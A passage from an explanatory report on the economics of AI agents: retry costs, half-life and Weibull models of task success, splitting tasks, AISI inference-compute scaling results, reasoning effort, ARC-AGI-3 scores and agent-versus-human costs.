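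Better tests would also help. With the Llama values above, tests that accepted only 1% of wrong programs would raise the ceiling from 72% to 97%. The owner would then gain far more from spending money on tests than from buying more attempts. However, Stroebl and colleagues note that people deploying such systems rarely have human-written tests, and tests written by a model can also be faulty.

### The half-life model

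An agent's chance of success also falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for how fast it falls, using results from METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents. The results covered 170 tasks in software and related fields, with length again measured by how long a task takes a human.

In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, however far it has already got. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the 50% time horizon *h* acts as a half-life. The chance of finishing a task of length *T* is

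2^(−T/h)

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Success would fall this way if a task were a chain of steps and failing any step ruined the whole task. Ord takes the fit between this pattern and the data as indirect evidence that the agents studied were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

High reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. Under the half-life model, the 80% time horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for it, and the measured figure was 15. These shorter horizons can matter more to a buyer than the 50% horizon. METR's review of such measures points out that going from 95% to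 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%.

### When an agent is cheaper than a person

The half-life model gives a limit on the length of task for which retrying pays. Let *w* be a person's hourly wage, and let *c* now be what the agent's calls cost for each hour that the task would take a person. Checking is free, and the owner starts again from the beginning after each failed run. One run costs *cT*, and a success takes 2^(T/h) runs on average, so the cost per success is

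cT × 2^(T/h)

The person costs *wT*. The two are equal when 2^(T/h) = w/c, so the agent is cheaper on tasks up to a length of

T* = h × log₂(w/c)

If an agent with a two-hour horizon costs $1.20 per hour of task and a person earns $120 per hour, the break-even task length is 13.3 hours. Cutting the price of the agent's calls tenfold raises this to 19.9 hours. Doubling its horizon to four hours at the original price raises it to 26.6 hours.

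Each halving of the price adds *h* hours, here two, to the break-even length. If prices fell tenfold every year, the break-even length would grow by 6.6 hours a year. Doubling the horizon would double it to 26.6 hours, and achieving the same increase through price alone would require calls to become a hundred times cheaper. Under these assumptions, a model that stays on track for longer is worth much more than a cheaper one.

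At the break-even length of 13.3 hours, only one run in a hundred succeeds. The owner has to generate about a hundred attempts at more than a day's work, and the calculation assumes that checking them is free. That is plausible for a program with a good test suite, but not if a person has to read each attempt. The calculation also assumes that cost rises in proportion to length. In practice, long runs cost more per step because the model rereads a growing history, which would shorten the break-even length. Earlier detection of failures would raise it, since the calculation assumes that the owner notices a failure only at the end. If the owner could spot every failure as it happened and restart at once, the break-even length would be about 18.7 hours.

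### What if the failure rate changes during a task?

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. The revised model uses the Weibull distribution, a standard curve in the study of how long things last. It makes the chance of success

2^(−(T/h)^κ)

When κ (kappa) is 1, this is the half-life model. The failure rate rises during the task when κ is above 1 and falls when κ is below 1, so in the second case an agent that survives the early part becomes less likely to fail. Ord gives a value of about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. So a person with the same horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

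The break-even length becomes h × (log₂(w/c))^(1/κ), and it changes a lot with κ:

| κ | Break-even length | Calls ten times cheaper | Horizon doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (falling failure rate) | 47.0 hours | 92.3 hours | 93.9 hours |
| 1 (constant) | 13.3 hours | 19.9 hours | 26.6 hours |
| 1.5 (rising) | 7.1 hours | 9.3 hours | 14.1 hours |

If κ is 0.6, a tenfold price cut helps almost as much as doubling the horizon. The argument that cheap calls extend what agents can do is therefore much stronger if the failure rate really falls during a task.

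The evidence that it does is weak. Suppose an agent finishes half of all two-hour tasks. If it has an even chance on each one, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. But it might always finish half of the tasks and never the others, in which case both runs will succeed 50% of the time. The average success rate can't distinguish these cases. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easier and harder tasks can produce an overall curve with κ below 1 even if the failure rate on each single task is constant or rising. Ord (2025) had raised a similar possibility in a footnote.

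Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks to separate the two explanations. No model showed clear evidence of a falling failure rate. In the older of two data releases, results for all five leading models pointed to a rising rate. In the newer release, that result disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated. The method also assumes that the mix of easier and harder tasks is the same at every length, which cannot be confirmed from the data. Even a κ above 1 might only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

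Differences between tasks also make retries less useful. Zhao cites a finding by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in this data, the agent either always succeeded or always failed. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. After one failure, the next run is therefore more likely to fail too, as on SWE-bench Lite. The break-even lengths in the table are based on the assumption that all tasks of a given length are equally hard, so they are too long for the hard ones.

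### Splitting a task into parts

Retrying a whole task discards whatever the failed run got right. If the same agent, with a two-hour horizon and a constant failure rate, attempts a 40-hour task, each run costs $48 and has about a one-in-a-million chance of success (1 in 2^20). The expected cost of a success is therefore about $50 million, compared with the $4,800 a person would charge.

If we divide the task into twenty two-hour parts, we can check each part before going on and repeat only the parts that fail. Each part passes half the time, so it takes two attempts on average, and the whole task costs an average of $96, twice the price of a single run. With *n* equal parts, the expected cost is cT × 2^(T/(nh)). The break-even limit then applies to each part instead of the whole task, so the work can be any length if it divides into pieces short enough to check.

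The savings come from the checks. Without them, all twenty parts would still have to succeed at the first attempt, and the chance of that is still one in a million. If the failure rate falls during a task, splitting the task without checking the parts can lower the chance of success, because each fresh start brings back the high early failure rate. With κ at 0.6, a single 40-hour run would succeed about once in 66 attempts, for an expected cost of about $3,100, while twenty unchecked two-hour runs would all succeed only once in a million.

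The checks also have to be strict, because a verifier that is adequate for a single short task can be too weak for a long one. If each check accepts 5% of wrong results, the chance that all twenty accepted parts are right is only 38%. If each accepts 25%, as the tests did in the HumanEval example, the chance is about 1%.

The task must also suit this method. Someone must know its parts in advance, and it must be possible to judge each part before the later ones exist. For example, a poor choice of database in the first week of a software project might pass every test until the fifth week, when the owner would have to redo everything built on it. The agent must also be able to undo failed parts. It can restore an old version of a file, but it cannot unsend an email. Contract negotiation meets few of these conditions, but software often meets them because programmers already divide it into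 modules, write tests for them and keep old versions.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a task as finely as possible in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that tried to write out the whole solution in one go usually managed five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

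The researchers gave each move to a separate call. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. Because each call starts fresh, confusion from one step does not carry over into the next. *LEAD* (2026) describes the same benefit for this puzzle and another, Checkers Jumping.

No outside verifier checked the moves. The program sampled answers for each step until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the answer that first gets *m* votes ahead is right with probability

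1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m)

With an error rate of one in a thousand and no voting, the first error would come after about a thousand moves on average. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion. The risk of any error over a million moves is then about 0.1%, and the run finished with every move correct.

The same theory explains why the parts had to be so small. With one move per call, the expected cost grows in proportion to s × ln(s), where *s* is the number of moves in the task, because a longer task needs only a slightly larger lead at each step. If each call makes several moves, the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, because two samples seldom agree on a whole sequence.

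Meyerson and colleagues projected the cost of the full run for several models and chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model that does no long reasoning before it answers. The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors per move, but its higher price outweighed the savings from needing fewer votes. The researchers estimate that their choice saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. Once a model is right most of the time on each small step, the price of a call can matter more than further gains in quality.

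Voting works only if different samples contain different mistakes. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1-mini got no move wrong both times. But in the full run, some moves were much harder than others, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The error rate rose to around 10% when an answer ran past about 700 tokens, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled. The program therefore discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong.

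The puzzle suits this method unusually well because every position fits in a short prompt and has one right next move, so a program can compare answers exactly. The researchers also gave the model the strategy, because they wanted to test whether it could follow clear instructions for a very long time. An ordinary computer program could do the same job without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system could divide a task into such steps itself, which was one of AutoGPT's weaknesses in 2023.

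## Which kinds of task respond to a larger budget?

We cannot predict from the formulas for retries and split tasks which real tasks benefit from a larger budget. Measuring this requires raising the budget on many kinds of task while keeping the model and the loop the same. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and reported the results in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Larger budgets helped most with very hard mathematics, expert exam questions and hacking. They helped little with software tasks, where usual budgets are already large, and almost not at all with medical tasks.

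### How the experiment worked

The researchers tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Each model worked on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench: 86 jobs in a command-line terminal, with software tests to check the result.
- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 problems from real software projects, also with tests.
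- FrontierMath: 12 problems, with code to verify each answer.
- Humanity's Last Exam: 100 expert questions from many disciplines, with an answer key.
- HealthBench: 100 difficult medical conversations, which a separate model grades against criteria that physicians wrote.

They also reused AISI's earlier results on two hacking tests. Ten models attempted the first, a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks in which an agent has to find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a system. Five models attempted the second, The Last Ones, which is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

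Budgets ranged from 5 million tokens per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. These totals include the history that the model rereads at every step. The program compacted this history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens.

On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten runs at every task. In five of these runs, the program showed the model after each answer whether it was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other five, the program confirmed only that it had saved the answer. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended early if another model judged three in a row to be equivalent. The researchers counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, even when the model had no feedback.

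### Gains beyond the usual budget

McFadyen and colleagues compared success at two budgets, the largest that other testers commonly use and their own much larger limit. The last column below shows each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the budget increase, which makes the rows easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Increase | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
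|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached 10 million tokens. The benchmark looks unresponsive to a larger budget only because its usual budget was already close to the limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Software tasks therefore need large budgets, but most testers already provide them. Performance on SWE-Bench Pro levelled off sooner, and nearly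 doubling the budget added almost nothing.

The FrontierMath figure is the least certain. It is based on 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than one and a half extra problems. The gain also varied between models by almost as much as its average, and newer models may have been trained on some of these problems, which are public.

On HealthBench, the models left almost all of the extra budget unspent. At least 99.5% of runs ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers, usually long before 10 million tokens. These models soon ran out of different answers to a medical question, but they had no tools on this benchmark, so the result does not show what they could do with millions of tokens of useful work, such as searching the medical literature. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the cause could be missing knowledge, the automatic grader or a loop poorly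 suited to the task.

Runs on SWE-Bench Pro mostly ended the same way. On TerminalBench, by contrast, about a third of the runs without feedback used up their whole budget. An agent using a terminal has new output to read after every command, whereas a model answering from memory has only its own earlier answers. But access to tools does not fully explain which tasks gain from a larger budget, because Humanity's Last Exam offered no tools and still showed one of the largest gains.

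### What feedback adds

Much of the benefit came from letting the model answer more than once. Compared with the first answer alone, further answers in the same run raised success most on Humanity's Last Exam (17.3 points) and least on FrontierMath (6.4 points). The gain was about 14 points on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, and about 10 on TerminalBench.

Telling the model whether it was right made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. The test excluded multiple-choice questions, so the model could not work through a list of options. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no statistically clear effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, this may be because the agent can run code and so gets some feedback of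 its own. That would not explain the result on HealthBench, where the model had no tools and learned its score after each answer.

Feedback also reduced the number of answers models needed on TerminalBench. They got 90% of the benefit within five answers with feedback but needed 14 without it. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, three answers were enough with or without feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, models needed 12 or 13.

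Even in the runs without feedback, the researchers gave credit if any answer was right, which in effect added a verifier at the end. A user who receives only the last answer would do worse. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, success fell on most benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. It did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a working repair kept it. In a small pilot, a model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so a user may not always need an answer key.

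### One long run or ten short ones

An owner can spend the same budget on one long run (serial scaling) or divide it among several independent runs (parallel scaling). McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full budget with ten runs at a tenth of it each, and counted the ten as a success if any of them solved the task:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs do better |
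|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

On the first two benchmarks, a model can write a complete answer in a few thousand tokens, so starting over uses little of the budget. An agent repairing software has to read the code and find the fault before it can change anything, and ten runs repeat that work ten times. Splitting a small budget across several runs of such a task leaves each run too short to finish.

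HealthBench scores therefore rise a lot with parallel attempts but barely with longer ones. But the 78.4% is coverage, or pass@k, so reaching it in practice depends on someone picking out the right attempt. For this comparison, the researchers counted an answer as right if it scored above 0.38, the median, on the physicians' criteria. A patient who asks a chatbot ten times has no such criteria and may not be able to tell which reply is best. Picking out the right attempt is more realistic on SWE-Bench Pro if the project has good tests, but ten runs add only 2.8 points there.

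Parallel runs helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run than with ten short ones. A model that can detect and correct its mistakes within a run benefits less from starting again.

### What newer models add

To see how model quality interacts with budget, McFadyen and colleagues separated three kinds of improvement. A newer model might solve tasks that older ones could not, solve the same tasks more reliably, or use fewer tokens to solve them. The researchers counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two separate runs solved it. They then estimated how each measure changed with release date for a task of average difficulty. Converted into changes from the oldest model to the newest, about a year apart, their estimates are:

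| Benchmark | Chance that a task is within reach | Success rate on tasks within reach | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| Capture-the-flag | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

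Newer models could solve more tasks on every benchmark, and they solved them more reliably on all but HealthBench. They used far fewer tokens on hacking tasks, but no fewer on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the two main benchmarks where a larger budget helped most.

This supports the view that model quality matters more than price, because a price cut doesn't help with a task that the model fails however long it runs. But the benefit of a larger budget can also depend on model quality. On hacking, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models tended to gain more from each tenfold increase. The other three benchmarks showed little or no such trend.

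On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best current models, the same increase lengthened it from roughly 2 hours to 14. The twentyfold increase in budget therefore made horizons six or seven times as long, while the best models' horizons were about three times as long as the other model's at either budget. Cheaper calls could make a large difference in hacking to any model that is already good enough to use them. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

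### Why cost per success falls and then rises

AISI published its first results on hacking budgets in March 2026, with the security company Irregular. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

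A logarithmic curve has a consequence for cost per success. Suppose an agent starts to succeed at 1 million tokens, gains 10 points with each doubling, pays 20 cents per million tokens and always spends its whole budget:

| Budget per run | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million | 3.2% | $0.25 | $7.77 |
| 2 million | 10% | $0.40 | $4.00 |
| 4 million | 20% | $0.80 | $4.00 |
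| 8 million | 30% | $1.60 | $5.33 |
| 32 million | 50% | $6.40 | $12.80 |

A very short run almost always fails, so its cost is wasted. In a very long run, money is also spent continuing attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success is $3.77, at about 2.7 million tokens. In general, this minimum comes at *e* (about 2.718) times the budget at which success begins. When AISI and Irregular measured difficult tasks, both found that cost per success fell and then rose as the budget grew.

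The run length with the lowest cost per success stays the same whatever the price of a token. If prices fell tenfold, a success at 2.7 million tokens would cost 38 cents, but 2.7 million tokens would still be the best length for an owner who only wants the most successes per dollar. That owner would use the savings to attempt more tasks.

An owner with one particular task to finish would also make the runs longer. If a success is worth $10, the most profitable budget in this example is about 7 million tokens, which gives a 29% chance of success. If calls are ten times cheaper, the most profitable budget is about 72 million tokens, which gives a 62% chance. A tenfold price cut therefore raises the chance of success by about 33 percentage points, and further tenfold cuts add the same again until the curve flattens. Repeated short runs cannot always replace a long one. The tasks that AISI's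 agents solved only after 10 million tokens would fail in every 2.7-million-token run. In an extreme case, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI cautions that these results may not carry over to other fields. It lists code, hacking and mathematics as the areas where extra budget seems to help most. In all three, an agent can check its work and recover from errors.

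### More reasoning at each step

An agent's owner can pay for longer reasoning before each step as well as for more steps, usually through an effort setting. In an early test, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found little benefit from longer reasoning. Their paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000. They compared high reasoning with low or no reasoning for four of the models, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

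That is close to what we would expect if extra reasoning made no difference, since about half of the comparisons would go each way by chance, with some ties. The result is therefore weak evidence that reasoning does harm. The test also used models from 2025, and its high setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, compared with the 16,000 per call that McFadyen and colleagues allowed.

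Spending more in other ways brought similarly uneven returns. On eight of the nine benchmarks, the most expensive model was not worth choosing at any budget. On a web-browsing test, Kapoor and colleagues paid $1,577 to run one combination of model and agent program and $171 to run another, and the two differed in accuracy by two percentage points. On three other benchmarks, agents that explicitly checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, which suggests that what an agent does with its tokens matters more than how many it uses. But stronger models may also check their work more often, so the checks may not have caused all of that difference.

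Tests of newer models mostly show gains from reasoning, but the gains vary in size. *OccuBench* (2026) tests agents on professional tasks in simulated workplaces. GPT-5.2 completed 54.7% of them without reasoning and 82.2% at its highest reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 70.2% to 73.8%, but its lowest setting already included some reasoning. On the financial spreadsheets in *MBABench-2.0* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 86.9 points at low effort, 88.3 at high and 90.1 at maximum.

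Averages like these can hide losses on individual tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compares which tasks agents solve at neighbouring settings. In one comparison, the higher setting solved 16 more tasks overall but failed some that the lower one had solved. Chance could explain these reversals, since the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Overspending is a more consistent problem, because a high setting also wastes tokens on tasks that a low one can already do. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got full marks at all five settings on two software tasks, and on one of them the highest setting cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. Since no setting could improve on full marks, these results don't show whether reasoning helps on harder tasks.

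Low effort can waste tokens too. On *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which tests how agents search for a working chain of tools, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. An agent that reasons too little spends tokens on unproductive searches. In the harder version of the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished 10% of its five-task episodes at low effort and 90% at high, with almost no change in tokens per solved task.

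The gains are less clear in open-ended research. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) tested how well coding agents could find good statistical models for data. At higher effort, the agents used more tokens, wrote longer code and produced more candidate models, but quality improved on only some measures. Among runs of the same agent, higher spending was usually not consistently linked to better results. The clearest exception was one agent's work on a brain-scan task.

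### Adding more agents

Some systems use the budget to run several agents that share a task and exchange messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) estimates how many model calls this takes. If one agent needs *k* calls, *n* agents working separately need about *nk*, and *n* agents debating for *d* rounds need about *dnk*, plus one call in each case to combine the results. If *k* is 10, a single agent needs 10 calls, four separate agents need 41, and four agents debating for three rounds need 121.

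Whether the extra calls are worth paying for should depend on the structure of the task, and that study was designed partly to test this. Four agents reading the annual reports of four companies can each take one and work at the same time. If every step needs the result of the previous step, as in tracing a fault through a program, only one agent can usefully work at a time. Each handover between agents can also lose information that a single agent would have had in its history.

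Messages between agents add further costs. If every agent talks to every other, 4 agents form 6 pairs and 16 agents form 120. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured the effect in teams of agents that build software. Token efficiency did not change in proportion to team size, and unstructured communication made larger teams more expensive. Giving the agents a fixed structure for coordination could limit the overhead. Cheaper calls make large teams more affordable without making sequential tasks easier to divide among agents.

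### ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games

Most of the tests so far resemble work that models have practised in training. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to avoid this. An agent plays simple turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal itself. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, while the leading models at the time all scored below 1%.

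The scoring penalizes brute force. Each level's score is the ratio of a skilled human player's action count to the agent's, squared and capped at 100%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and an agent that takes five times as many actions gets 4%. Reasoning between actions does not lower the score, so an owner can usefully spend a larger budget on more reasoning but not on more trial and error. Squaring also exaggerates progress, since halving wasted moves can multiply a low score several times.

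Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a record at the time, in a test that cost over $10,000 for 55 games, or more than $180 per game (ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, about 18 times the score of GPT-5.5 from three months earlier (Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*). ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.2% on 24 July 2026.

Price alone cannot explain the jump from 1.5% to 30.2%, because Opus 4.8 had already used a large budget with little effect. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, but the scores alone do not rule out that a larger budget also contributed.

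The program around the model also mattered. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI retested its model with two general-purpose settings on and claimed a higher score than Opus 5's. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepted such settings as fair because any customer could use them and nobody had designed them for the test.

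ARC Prize now reports results both ways. Its second set-up keeps the model's hidden reasoning between calls and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs:

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept between calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
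| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In both columns, the maximum setting cost the least, probably because more reasoning at each step saved more in wasted steps than it cost. Keeping the reasoning between calls raised the score at every setting and cut the cost. Here a better loop did more than a price cut could have, because the cheapest run in the right-hand column cost less and scored far higher than any run in the left-hand one.

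GPT-6 Astra now needed fewer actions than people to play the games, but it was still much more expensive. If the test again had 55 games, the best run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per attempted game and another $5 for each one they completed, so a completed game cost about a twentieth as much with a human player.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with the more generous set-up by December 2026. Tufa Labs won a separate competition on ARC-AGI-3, scoring 72.56% with an open-source system that runs offline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries as purpose-built systems that work under strict limits on computing power. Specialised design can evidently replace a lot of spending on this kind of game, but it may not carry over to others. In an earlier test with Duke University, which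 The Decoder also reports, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-written program to help it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

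## Do agents stay cheaper than people as tasks get longer?

People charge for their time, so a task that takes ten times as long costs about ten times as much. Whether agents remain cheaper on longer tasks depends on how quickly their costs grow. In July 2026, AISI compared human time with token use on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. For each task, it plotted the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it against the time a skilled person would take. Token use grew in proportion to human time raised to a power of between 0.7 and 1.0, which means a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. At the lower end of that range, agents would become cheaper relative to people as tasks got longer.

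AISI's rough token counts suggest instead that token use grows faster than task length. AISI puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, a one-hour task at millions and a week of work at billions. Each step takes about a thousand times as many tokens, although an hour is only 60 times as long as a minute and a 40-hour week only 40 times as long as an hour. The counts fit growth in proportion to task length (a power of 1.0) only if we read them very loosely, for example as 400,000 tokens for a minute, 25 million for an hour and a billion for a week. They do not fit a power of 0.7. AISI describes the analysis behind the counts as forthcoming, so the cost of week-long tasks is especially uncertain.

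### What a week of work costs

Most of an agent's tokens are history that it rereads from the cache at a low price. Suppose that 95% of the tokens are cached input, 4% are new input and 1% are output. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2, a million tokens then cost 19 cents for cached input, 40 cents for new input and 40 cents for output, or 99 cents in total. The same mix costs about 30 cents on GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-priced model, at the prices that OpenAI listed in November 2026. The table takes the bottom of each of AISI's ranges and compares it with a software engineer paid $120 an hour:

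| Length of task | Tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 1,000 | $0.001 | $0.0003 | $2 |
| One hour | 1 million | $0.99 | $0.30 | $120 |
| One 40-hour week | 1 billion | $990 | $295 | $4,800 |

On Fable 5.2, the agent's cost rises from a two-thousandth of the person's to about a fifth as tasks get longer. At 5 billion tokens, which is still within AISI's range for a week-long task, the agent would cost slightly more than the person. The agent's cost also depends on caching. If only 85% of the tokens came from the cache, with 13% new input and 2% output, a billion tokens would cost $2,270. With no caching, they would cost over $8,000.

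Two examples of long runs suggest lower costs. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete its simulated network attack, The Last Ones. The minimum of 30 million tokens works out to 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. If "weeks" means two to four, the rate was about 6 to 12 million tokens per hour of human work. At these rates, a 40-hour task would need 60 to 500 million tokens and cost about $60 to $500 on Fable 5.2.

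AISI's method also understates the agents' cost, because it counts only the cheapest successful run and leaves out failed runs. Newer models probably solved many of the longest tasks, and some of these models use fewer tokens, so the trend across all the tasks may be flatter than the trend for any one model.

The time a person would need for a single task is a poor predictor of what an agent will cost to run on it. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Experts' ratings of how long each problem would take had a correlation of only 0.32 with the number of tokens agents used, where 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly. On about 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than on the average problem rated at over an hour. AISI's trend can still hold,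 since it covers a much wider range of task lengths.

Spending also varied between runs of the same agent on the same problem. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and the largest gap was 30-fold. The expensive runs were no more accurate than mid-cost runs, and agents reopened and re-edited the same files more often in them. Agents also tended to spend more on problems that every model failed, about 2 million more tokens per problem for Kimi K2. When Bai and colleagues asked agents to predict their own token use, the predictions were nearly always too low, so agents cannot yet reliably estimate the cost of a task in advance.

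Heavy users already spend more on agents than on wages. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, and that the 90th percentile was $23,000. By comparison, an eight-hour day of human work at $150 an hour costs $1,200. One researcher can run many agents at once, so these figures do not show that agents cost more than people for the same work. OpenAI estimated that agents completed 35% of assignments that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March.

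### How long are the tasks that agents can finish?

The comparison with wages matters only for tasks that agents can complete. METR's time horizons give the best-known estimates of how long those tasks are. METR revised its figures after expanding its test from 170 tasks to 228, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
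|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The intervals are wide because there are few long tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the revised test that take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May 2026, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements beyond that point were unreliable.

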